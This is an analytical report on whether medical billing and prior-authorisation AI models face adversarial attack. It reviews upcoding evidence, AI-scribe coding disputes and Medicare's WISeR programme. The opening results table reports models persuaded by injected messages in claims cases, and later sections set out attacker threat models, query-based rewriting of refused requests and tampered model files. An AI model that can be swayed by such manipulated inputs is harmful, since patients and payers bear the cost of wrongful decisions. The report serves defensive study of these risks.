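| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 39.2% | 52.4% | 74.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | 19.6% | 46.4% | 62.1% | 36.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 8.6% | 18.5% | 28.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 3.0% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 22.4% |
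| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning | 46.7% | 51.4% | 94.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

"Reasoning" here means working through the problem in writing before answering. Yao and colleagues used seven combinations of model and reasoning setting to compare a separate message with the same words inside the request. The separate message persuaded the model more often in six of them, the exception being GPT-6.1-Sol, and a repeat of the experiment confirmed the gap in four. The label on the message may explain some of the gap, since only three combinations kept a clear gap when the labels were identical. Customers who argued, pleaded or threatened without claiming a new fact had almost no effect.

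GPT-6.1-Sol's perfect record is encouraging, but the cases were not chosen independently of the model. It was one of two models that checked them in advance, and Yao and colleagues kept only those it had judged correctly. They also ran it once per case, whereas the other models had two runs in these comparisons. The models that failed were mostly smaller and cheaper, and an insurer with millions of claims might well prefer such models.

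As of December 2026, a few searches had found no published attack on a language model that decides medical claims or prior authorisations, the approvals that US insurers require before some treatments. Related studies test other parts of the work. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested models on writing the requests, and *InsClaimBench* (2026) compared six models and human evaluators on deciding whether insurance claims were payable and how much was due.

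Prior authorisation could fail in the way Yao and colleagues describe. An insurer may pay for an expensive arthritis drug only after two cheaper ones have failed, and a letter could claim a failure that never happened. But the insurer often has no verified sheet to compare with the letter, because the doctor who wants the approval also wrote the chart. A model that accepts a false treatment history from that chart may still apply the insurer's criteria correctly. To catch the lie, the insurer would need evidence from elsewhere, such as pharmacy records of the drugs the patient collected.

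## What is observed in real billing and claims review

Insurers rarely have an independent record to compare with a patient's chart, so most evidence about real billing comes from patterns in large numbers of claims. These patterns can show that doctors, hospitals and insurers record more illness when they are paid more for doing so. It is harder to tell whether the extra illness is real, and harder still to tell whether anyone has fooled a model.

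### What the payment rules reward

Medicare pays a fixed sum for each diagnosis-related group (DRG). Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022), in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, explain that the sum reflects the average national cost of treating patients in that group, and that the hospital keeps whatever it does not spend as profit. A hospital can therefore earn more by spending less on a patient, as well as by adding codes.

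Other payments depend on codes in different ways, which Dai, Kvedar and Polsky compare in *Policy brief* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025).

| Payment | What raises it | Who gets the extra money |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum for a hospital stay | A secondary diagnosis that puts the stay in a higher tier | The hospital |
| Fee for a doctor's visit | A higher visit level, on a scale from 1 to 5 | The doctor or health system |
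| Yearly sum for each member of a private Medicare plan | Diagnoses that raise the member's risk score | The insurer, and the doctor only if their contract shares it |

An insurer that pays for hospital stays and visits wants low codes. If it also runs Medicare Advantage plans, which are private Medicare plans, it wants high codes for their members, because the government pays more for people who look sicker.

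### Measuring upcoding

The best measurements come from Medicare Advantage. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, used the fact that people do not become sicker by changing insurers. If some of a county's residents move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the county's average risk score should stay the same unless the plans record more illness for the same people. Suppose the average would be h under traditional Medicare's coding, a share p of residents are in private plans, and the plans score their members higher by a fraction u. The county's average is then roughly

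h × (1 + p × u).

If u is 10% and p grows from 20% to 30%, the average rises from 1.02h to 1.03h. Because the average covers everyone in the county, it makes little difference whether healthier or sicker people switch. Geruso and Layton found that private plans gave their members risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

This figure measures extra coding, which may be accurate. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every chronic illness at an office visit, so their records may understate how sick their patients are.

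Researchers and lobbyists cite estimates of $12 billion a year, $40 billion and $50 billion for Medicare Advantage, but they do not always give the period, and the estimates may not count the same codes. Hospital coding intensity was also rising well before generative AI. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites an analysis of several states that found inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, compared with earlier coding practice.

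Shekhar and colleagues tried to identify the hospitals responsible, using 11.2 million Medicare claims from 2017. They ranked hospitals in three ways, by high spending after allowing for each patient's medical history, by rare combinations of diagnosis codes, and by how unusual their mix of DRGs was compared with similar hospitals. They then combined the rankings with an instant-runoff vote. The US Department of Justice had named 21 of the top 50 hospitals in the combined ranking in press releases about fraud, compared with about 1 in 20 hospitals nationally.

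The result is impressive for a method that used no examples of known fraud. But the press releases cover many offences, including kickbacks, so the match does not prove that these hospitals upcoded. A method that compares hospitals with their peers would also miss a practice that every hospital adopted at once.

### Separating gaming from real illness

A plan that reports many diagnoses may be dishonest, or it may have sick members. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, model the choice as a balance between payment and cost. In their simplest example, a plan reports a share d of its members as having a disease, while the true share is d*. It chooses d to maximise

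d − λ(d − d*)².

The first term is the payment. The second is the cost of exaggerating, such as the risk of a penalty, and λ measures how much this cost deters the plan. The plan's best choice is d = d* + 1/(2λ).

| Plan | λ | True share | Reported share | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| B | 30 | 12% | 13.7% | 1.7 points |

Half of Plan A's reported diagnoses are false, but an auditor who looked only for high reporting rates would investigate Plan B. Chang and colleagues instead estimate what each plan would have reported about the other's members. Plan A would have reported 17% of Plan B's members as having the disease, while Plan B reported 13.7%, so Plan A is more willing to exaggerate. In practice, the estimate is made by comparing similar people enrolled in different plans.

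The method ranks plans but doesn't measure how much any of them exaggerates. It also treats every remaining difference between similar patients as gaming, so a plan whose doctors diagnose real disease more thoroughly would look dishonest. On Medicare claims, the ranking correlated with the prevalence of for-profit providers, which researchers suspect drives gaming. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the ranking matches proven cases of gaming.

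Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, estimate the share of reported diagnoses that are false. They rely on the fact that a real disease has consequences and a false code does not. Suppose that in trustworthy data 60% of people with diabetes take a certain drug, compared with 10% of similar people without it, a difference of 50 percentage points. In a private plan's data, only 50% of the people coded as diabetic take the drug, so the difference is 40 points. The estimated share of false codes is

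(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%.

In a group that is 80% diabetic and 20% healthy, 50% would take the drug (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%). If the plan had actually prevented some diabetes, fewer members would have the code, but 60% of those with it would still take the drug, so the estimate would correctly be zero.

The method needs data that nobody had a reason to distort, and the disease must have the same consequences in both datasets. Zapzalka and colleagues use traditional Medicare as their example of undistorted data. This is reasonable for many office diagnoses but doubtful for hospital stays, because hospitals earn more for severe codes. A plan would also appear to report false diagnoses if it restricted access to the drug or began recording mild diabetes that did not need the drug, even if every code was true. The same problem is central to the dispute over AI and billing.

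### The dispute over AI and coding intensity

"Coding intensity" is the severity that the codes on a claim express. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover one in three Americans, blames AI for part of the recent rise in coding intensity. Its members save money when hospitals code less severely. In March 2026, the association estimated that more aggressive, AI-enabled coding might account for about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide, made up of $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients.

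The supporting analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), covers only inpatient claims, so it can't support the outpatient figure, which makes up more than 70% of the total. Wennberg and colleagues used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and counted an admission as complex if its codes put it in a higher-paid tier. The complex share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others.

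To test whether patients were really sicker, the analysts looked at anaemia after childbirth, which usually follows heavy bleeding. Doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which also appears on claims. The table gives the share of maternity admissions with each.

| Hospitals | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
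| Anaemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as flat, but in the fast-growing group they rose by half. These hospitals also started with about half the others' rate of anaemia codes, which suggests they had been under-recording anaemia. In early 2025 the other hospitals recorded about 7.5 anaemia codes for every transfusion. At that ratio, the fast-growing hospitals would have coded anaemia in roughly 9% of admissions. By this rough calculation, sicker patients and the correction of earlier under-recording could explain about five points of the 8.3-point rise, leaving about three points unexplained.

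Gale (2026), in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*, reports an objection from Keisha Downes, who manages part of the billing process at the hospital group Beth Israel Lahey Health. She says that under the coding rules, a diagnosis counts if it needs evaluation, tests or extra monitoring, even if the patient doesn't get a transfusion. She is right, so claims data can't show how many of the new codes are false.

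One insurer in the association audited maternity charts from a hospital system where anaemia codes had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the coded cases met established clinical criteria. If the audited charts were typical, the true rate was below 4.7%, so most of the increase was unsupported. This is the strongest evidence of false coding in the dispute, but the hospital system was an extreme case, the insurer's own obstetrician took part in the audit, and the brief does not state how many charts the auditors read.

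The evidence linking AI to the rise is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues point out that the rise coincided with the spread of AI tools, and they list press releases from vendors, but they did not compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. About a quarter of the rise in the fastest-growing hospitals had already happened by early 2023, within a period they treat as before significant AI adoption.

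#### Better notes or inflated codes?

Trilliant Health studied six health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 13.5 to 19.5 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. Trilliant Health thinks fuller documentation is a more likely cause than fraud. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes Trilliant Health as a market intelligence company, so it sells information to the industry it was judging.

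The study had no comparison group, and most of its seven years came before the recent spread of scribes. New rules in 2021 also based visit levels less on the recorded history and examination and more on the difficulty of the decisions or the time spent. In earlier work, Trilliant Health found that the second-highest level alone grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits in physicians' offices between 2018 and 2023. The rise at the six systems may therefore mostly reflect the general trend.

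Many hospitals can respond to the same financial incentive without talking to each other, and some may also buy the same software. Fraud would therefore not require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated systems, contrary to what Trilliant Health argues. A code can also be too high without being fraudulent, since fraud involves intent or recklessness.

A study from the University of California, San Francisco does have a comparison group. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026), a trade report, describes its results for 1,565 physicians and 1.2 million visits. Medicare prices a doctor's work in relative value units, and physicians who used scribes billed 1.81 more units a week than those who did not, a difference worth about $3,044 per physician a year. Scribe users also saw about 0.8 more patients a week. An ordinary follow-up visit is worth between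 one and two units, so the extra patients alone could explain much of the gain. The value of each visit rose by only 0.04 units. Insurers did not refuse more of the claims, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra units came from more services, more accurate coding or exaggeration.

Vendors advertise much larger gains. Wennberg and colleagues quote one vendor that promises an extra $13,000 per clinician a year. A scribe company reported a gain of $1,004 per provider a month at one health system, according to PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026). Vendors have a reason to choose their most successful customers as examples, and insurers who want to show that AI inflates bills have a reason to quote the results.

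The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) is a nonprofit that evaluates health technology (Shryock, 2026, *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*). It neither pays claims nor bills for care. In its April 2026 report, PHTI concludes that providers' use of AI "is increasing billing intensity and inflating medical spending". That conclusion is stronger than the report's evidence, which comes largely from a closed workshop in January with hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investors and federal agencies. PHTI's executive director, Caroline Pearson, told Axios that both sides agreed coding intensity had risen but that there was not yet good data for 2025.

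PHTI's more important point is that accurate coding can also raise spending, which it had predicted a year earlier in *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025). Insurers set their prices at a time when doctors left many illnesses out of their notes. If software now records those illnesses, the same care costs more even when every code is accurate. GAO, which has no stake in the bills, considers the overall effect on spending uncertain.

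The American Hospital Association (AHA), whose member hospitals earn more from higher codes, responded in August 2026 with its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It calls the accusations unsubstantiated and attributes the rise to older and sicker patients, changes in coding rules, and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. As evidence, it cites a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, treating the index as a measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average payment weight of the DRGs that hospitals bill, so it would also rise if hospitals merely coded patients as sicker. Ageing also can't explain why anaemia after childbirth became eight times as common in one hospital system's records within two years.

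The AHA makes a stronger point when it points out that some insurers that accuse hospitals of upcoding also argue, for the purpose of Medicare payments, that their own members are sicker. This is a good reason to distrust either side's estimate of how much the other exaggerates, though it does not show that the hospitals' codes are right.

Coding intensity has risen, and at least one hospital system recorded a diagnosis that most of the patients given that code did not have. How much AI contributed is unknown. The only controlled comparison suggests a small effect per visit, but it covers doctors' visits at a single institution, not the hospital stays in the insurers' analysis.

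### Automatic downcoding

Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many claims for level 4 and level 5 visits by one level, unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Aetna Better Health applies similar reviews. According to PHTI, insurers also compare a doctor's visit levels with those of peers who have similar patients.

The AHA complains that some of these programmes lower payments without anyone reading the medical record, so the doctor has to appeal. An insurer that cuts payments to unusually high billers risks the same mistake as the auditor who picks Plan B, because a doctor whose patients are sicker than the insurer's data show would lose money for coding them correctly. Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after opposition from providers and scrutiny by state regulators, and legislators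 in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI-enabled downcoding.

Dai and colleagues expect an arms race in which early adopters of scribes gain for a while, insurers cut rates or downcode in response, and the advantage disappears. Two of the three work at Johns Hopkins University and the third at Massachusetts General Hospital, which has an interest in how insurers pay. The three expect clinics that adopt the tools late or not at all to lose out, because they face the lower rates without the earlier gains. PHTI cites federal data suggesting that hospitals without such tools are more often small, rural or independent.

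Doctors and insurers are thus adjusting to each other's software. But if a visit justified a level 4 payment, a fuller note that secures the payment is a workaround in Slee's sense rather than an attack.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation

In their 2019 *Science* article and the FAQ that followed it, Finlayson and colleagues had to imagine an insurer that used AI to approve treatments. Medicare now has a similar programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which started on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It will run until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

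Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that patients in the six states need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as spinal steroid injections. Six private technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. Each company receives a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. A human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

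These safeguards protect patients from wrongful denials. Someone trying to deceive the software would want a wrongful approval, and the human review rule does not cover approvals. The payment scheme offers some protection against wrongful approvals, because a company earns nothing from a procedure it approves and so has a reason to check.

The known problems with the programme, such as delays and denials of care, do not involve manipulated requests. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the government for records of the programme. The group's article *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) says that records the group had released earlier showed delays, denials of care and reports of patient harm. Hanson read the letters CMS had sent to four of the contractors. One contractor had 459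 cases waiting for a decision letter, another had sent no decision letters, and a third had what CMS called "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson adds that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

In July 2026 the Senate voted along party lines to reject an attempt to end the WISeR programme (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). WISeR was still running in November under a temporary spending law that expires on December 11, 2026. Congress could cut off its funding in the next spending bill.

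In prior authorisation, hospitals use AI to draft requests and appeals, and insurers use AI to assess them. Participants at PHTI's workshop described the long automated exchanges that result as "bot wars". A program that rewrites a refused request and sends it again gets information from each answer, much as a black-box attacker does. Whether this is an attack depends on what the program changes. Adding a missing test result helps the insurer decide correctly, while trying phrases until one works would exploit the software. The workshop report does not establish how often either happens.

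### Has anyone attacked a medical model in use?

A claim can end up with a higher code in at least three ways, only one of which involves a mistake by a coding model.

| What happened | Is the note true? | Is the code right? | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fuller note mentions a real illness that earlier notes left out | Yes | Yes | Compare the code with the chart |
| Someone records an illness the patient does not have | No | No | Compare the chart with tests and treatment |
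| A coding model misreads a true note | Yes | No | Run the model again on other truthful wordings |

Even the misread note is an adversarial example only if someone chose the wording to cause the error. The childbirth audit found codes that did not meet the clinical criteria, but it did not establish whether a person or a program had proposed them, or what wording any program had received.

The large legal cases also concern ordinary false coding. Trilliant Health mentions that Kaiser Permanente, which runs both hospitals and insurance plans, agreed to pay $556 million to resolve government allegations of fraudulent coding in Medicare Advantage. A false diagnosis there is a forgery rather than an adversarial example, because Medicare calculates those payments with a fixed formula.

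As of December 5, 2026, a search had found no documented case of an adversarial example being used against a medical model in clinical or billing use. The successful attacks in the literature are experiments. Ample evidence shows that people shape records to suit payment rules, which supports Finlayson and colleagues' argument about motives. But that evidence does not show that anyone has found truthful records that a deployed model gets wrong.

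The lack of reported adversarial attacks is weak evidence that they do not happen, because a successful one would be hard to recognise. An investigator would need the record before and after the change, the model's answer to each, and the correct answer, but insurers usually receive only the final version of the record. An auditor who checks whether the chart supports each code would pass a claim made up of true codes, even if someone had chosen them to mislead a model. A company that discovered an attack on its own product would also have little reason to publish it.

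How much the silence should count depends on how often an attack would become public. If n attacks have taken place and each has an independent chance q of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance that any one attack is publicly reported, were 1% (an invented figure), the chance of seeing no public report would be 61% after fifty attacks and less than 1% after five hundred. The lack of public reports would then be good evidence against hundreds of attacks, but almost no evidence against a few dozen. If nobody is checking for attacks, q could be far below 1%, and even hundreds could go unnoticed.

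Insurers and software companies could raise q without waiting for an incident. A company could keep each version of a note that its coding model receives, along with the codes the model returns, and have auditors review cases where a small change in wording raised the payment. The audit would also catch the model's ordinary errors, which are probably more common than attacks and cost the insurer just as much.

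## How attackers in medicine differ from those assumed in image benchmarks

Nobody has documented an adversarial example in clinical or billing use. One possible reason is that the attacker assumed in most experiments has little in common with the people who handle medical records. Medical imaging researchers took that assumption from benchmarks for everyday photographs.

### The rules of an image benchmark

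Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe a public ranking of image classifiers with typical rules:

1. The attacker receives an image from a test set and can't exchange it for another.
2. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 in small photographs, or 4/255 in larger ones.
3. The attacker knows everything about the model.
4. Any wrong answer counts as a success.

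A model's score is its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Testing every change is impossible, so the ranking runs four strong attacks and reports the share of images the model classifies correctly under all of them. True robust accuracy may be lower than the reported figure, but not higher. In the 2021 edition, the leading model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, correctly classified 92.2% of unaltered images and 66.6% of attacked ones. By January 2025 progress had levelled off, according to *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025).

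The 2018 medical experiments used nearly the same rules, limiting perturbations to about 5/255. They counted errors from healthy to diseased and from diseased to healthy, but a dermatologist who wants to bill for surgery gains only when the model classifies a benign mole as malignant.

### Why these rules fit few real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences and asked which real attackers they describe. They sorted attackers by what they can submit:

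- **Indistinguishable change:** the attacker must alter a given input so that nobody could tell it from the original.
- **Content-preserving change:** the attacker may alter a given input visibly if its content survives. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture to escape detection software, and their viewers don't mind.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine, such as a disguised face at a guarded entrance.
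- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that does a certain job, such as spam that still advertises a product.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues found plausible cases for every kind of attack except the one closest to the benchmark rules. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over without knowing any machine learning. This weakens the example that papers often use to justify those rules, in which the sign is subtly altered so that a car misreads it.

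An attacker may not have to alter anything. In a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. Many defences against tiny changes make the model err more often on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. These defences may also fail against large changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken under the benchmark rules. They drew a line across each digit at a random place and angle, and needed a median of six tries to find an error.

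In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simple tactics. They found no case of an adversarial example in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also studied a security company's phishing-website detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that have been known for decades.

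Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The researchers do not claim to have settled whether real attackers compute gradients, and write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated their point about the lack of evidence, this time for attacks on software that detects network intrusions.

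The frequency of attacks determines how much a defence is worth. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one that is slightly less accurate. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Before training costs, the robust model is worth having only if

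z < p × A.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy before it makes more errors overall. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models, but they consider a fraud detector that faces real customers a more likely target than a model for internal use. An insurer's claims model also faces real customers.

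### The defence of the benchmark attacker

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that these rules don't match real threats well. They defend the rules partly as a way to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a test of a million random inputs has only a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while someone who searches for it may find it quickly. They give the attacker full access, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when its opponents know how it works. An exact limit on how much the attacker can change an input also makes it possible to disprove a claim of robustness.

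Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with part of their critique. He argues that the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. Research on small changes is useful for studying such errors even if no real attacker would stick to small changes.

Experience with language models gives another reason to value simple rules. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that research on these models almost always places no limit on the attacker's input, which has made it harder to say what counts as a successful attack or to compare two defences. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) also defends limits on the size of a change, arguing in part that nobody can reduce similarity of meaning to a formula.

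Carlini and colleagues' most important claim for medicine is that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is true if the realistic attacker can do everything the benchmark attacker can. Someone who can edit an X-ray file can, but a billing clerk limited to codes the chart supports cannot. The clerk can't change a code by a small fraction or add any code at will, so a model might fail against the benchmark attacker and still withstand everything the clerk could truthfully submit. Carlini and colleagues recommend fitting the limits on the attacker to the task.

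### What medicine changes

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues listed features of American health care that they thought favoured attackers. They were thinking mainly of images, and several of these features work differently for clinical notes and billing codes.

Many people can lawfully create or change medical data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, which concerns tampering with training data, names radiology technicians, pathology staff and people who document care, and assumes that they can't touch the model's code. Lawful access helps an attacker most with notes and codes, because insiders write notes and choose codes as part of their job. No one's ordinary work involves changing pixels, so an image attacker needs special software and a chance to use it. The camera angle is an exception. The 2019 article by Finlayson and colleagues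 calls rotating a skin photograph a possible "ethical gray zone", since a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle.

Specialists often disagree about the right diagnosis, which helps an attacker who can choose the cases. A dermatologist could alter only pictures of moles that experts would argue about, and a reviewer would then struggle to prove that the model's answer was wrong. Vague wording protects the writer of a note in a similar way, and coders disagree even about unaltered records. But this uncertainty also limits what the attacker gains, because if half of all specialists would remove a certain mole, a request with the unaltered picture might well have succeeded too.

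Medical images are taken in standard positions and at standard exposures, which helps an attacker because the altered image doesn't have to work in changing light or from a moving car. Doctors' notes vary much more, which can hide an odd phrase but also makes a phrase that works in one note less likely to work in the next. Billing codes are the most standardised of the three. A biller can list every alternative code, which makes it easier to search for an attack that works, but an insurer can just as easily compare the biller's codes with those of similar hospitals.

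Developers of medical image models tend to start from the same few public networks, and an attack on one model often works on others built from the same network. Finlayson and colleagues say developers will probably publish their designs, because doctors and regulators expect transparency. Medical coding models built on the same public language model could also share weaknesses. Insurers' claims models are less exposed, because outsiders rarely see their design or training data. However, Pang and Li attacked a fraud detector without that information, and the rules that turn codes into Medicare's hospital payments are public.

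Hospitals update software slowly. In 2013 most still used the ninth edition of the ICD, published in 1978, although the tenth had come out in 1990. Finlayson and colleagues cite estimates that the change would cost major health centres up to $20 million each and take up to 15 years. Hospitals' record systems also had no shared way to verify that a message was unaltered. Gilmer and colleagues explain that when the attacker moves first, defenders have a large advantage because they can collect examples of the attack and retrain their models. A hospital that can't update its image classifier or coding model loses that advantage. Insurers and suppliers of online language models can update their models without waiting for hospitals, so a phrase or combination of codes that fooled a model last month may stop working.

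The large sums at stake give some people a motive to attack and payers a motive to check for attacks. One estimate cited by Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Billing codes affect payment most directly, notes affect it through the codes, and images matter only where a payment depends on them. Patients may be harmed even if they are not involved in the attack. Metz and Smith (2019) report Finlayson's concern that data altered to satisfy an insurer's software could stay in a patient's permanent record and affect later care.

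### Five possible attackers

The entries in this table are inferences from how each attacker works. The first row gives the benchmark attacker for comparison.

| Attacker | Goal | What they can edit | What they know about the model | How often they can try | Penalty if caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attacker | Any wrong answer | Every pixel, slightly | Everything | Without limit | None |
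| Clinician seeking approval for a patient | Approval of one treatment | The note and some codes | Little beyond past refusals | A few times per patient | Refusal if the record is true; loss of licence or prosecution if it is false |
| Billing department | Higher or more reliable payment | Codes on many claims | Payment rules and thousands of past decisions | On many claims, but seldom on the same one | Repayment, and heavy damages for false claims on federal money |
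| Insurer | Lower payments to providers; higher risk scores in Medicare Advantage | Data that passes through its systems | Everything about its own model, less about others | Often, in private | Action by regulators, lawsuits, and damages for false federal claims |
| Trial sponsor | Evidence that a product works | Images and readings from the trial | Possibly everything, if the regulator names the model in advance | Often in private, but one official submission | Rejection of the product and possible prosecution |
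| Outside intruder | Disruption, ransom or harm | Any file the break-in reaches | Little, unless the product uses a public model | Until someone notices | Prosecution for the break-in |

A clinician who attacks a model may have a sympathetic motive. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues imagined a doctor who is certain that a patient needs OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, but expects the insurer's risk model to reject the request. The doctor enters phrases or codes that an algorithm has selected to guarantee approval. If all of them are true, the doctor has not lied, but the insurer would still object.

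A billing department has more data but gets slow, limited feedback. The black-box attacks that succeed within a thousand queries try many versions of one input and see an answer each time. A billing department usually gets one answer per claim, perhaps weeks later, and each claim is about a different patient. It can therefore learn general rules more easily than it can perfect a single claim. One such rule is the Endocrine Society's advice not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity.

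A refusal may come from something other than the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as several layers that each mix machine learning with other techniques. The outermost layers block mass attempts, and attackers don't see the result at once. An insurer may also combine a model with fixed rules and human reviewers, so a claim that gets past the model could still be refused. But the contest over phishing pages suggests that expert knowledge can partly make up for poor feedback, and billing staff have plenty of that knowledge.

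An insurer has little reason to fool a model it owns, because it can change the model or its threshold. It would need an adversarial example only if it had to follow the output of someone else's model. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever an approved model finds diabetic eye disease. An insurer could add noise to mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify.

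Of the five attackers, the trial sponsor is closest to the one assumed in image benchmarks. If a regulator accepted a model's measurement of tumour size as evidence that a drug works, the sponsor might hold every image, run the model as often as it liked, and add noise only to the scans taken after treatment. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval, so the cost of computing gradients would be trivial. But the sponsor would have to alter many patients' scans, and each person involved could reveal it.

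An intruder can do more damage with less skill by locking or deleting files than by crafting adversarial examples. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) includes adversarial examples among the threats to clinical AI, but gives particular attention to tampered model files in public repositories, which can plant a hidden fault without a break-in at the hospital. According to Metz and Smith, the researchers behind the *Science* article were less worried about hackers than about doctors, hospitals and other organisations seeking money.

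Some papers suggest a motive for attacks without showing that anyone has it. *Medusa* (2025), which describes an attack on medical models that look up reference material, calls its threat "highly plausible" because an attacker could fabricate evidence of misdiagnosis and claim compensation. The claimant would still have to explain how the altered image got into the system and show that the wrong report caused harm.

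### Why not simply forge the record?

The stop-sign objection, that attackers have simpler options than adversarial examples, applies to medicine too. A dishonest provider can submit an image of another patient's melanoma or add a false code, and neither requires knowledge of machine learning. Finlayson and colleagues themselves mention a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures without using adversarial examples and was sentenced to 22 years in prison.

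Their reply for images is that fraud would escalate. Clinics would turn to invisible changes only after insurers had begun to catch swapped pictures.

This reply is sound only under narrow conditions. The insurer must rely on a model's reading of the image, check whose body it shows, and have no secure copy of the original. The case must also be borderline, or a human reviewer would see that the model was wrong. Even then, the clinic wouldn't have to alter an image. It could submit several genuine photographs and hope the model misclassified one. If a model misclassified 10% of benign moles as malignant, and its errors on different photographs were independent, five photographs would give a 41% chance of at least one "malignant" result (1 − 0.9⁵). Errors on photographs of the same mole are surely related, so the real chance would be lower.

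The objection is much stronger for codes because they are so easy to forge. Adding a false code takes seconds, and it will often succeed unless someone compares the claim with the chart. The penalties make it risky, however. Under the U.S. Code's *False claims* provision, part of the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false or fraudulent claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000 per claim before adjustment for inflation.

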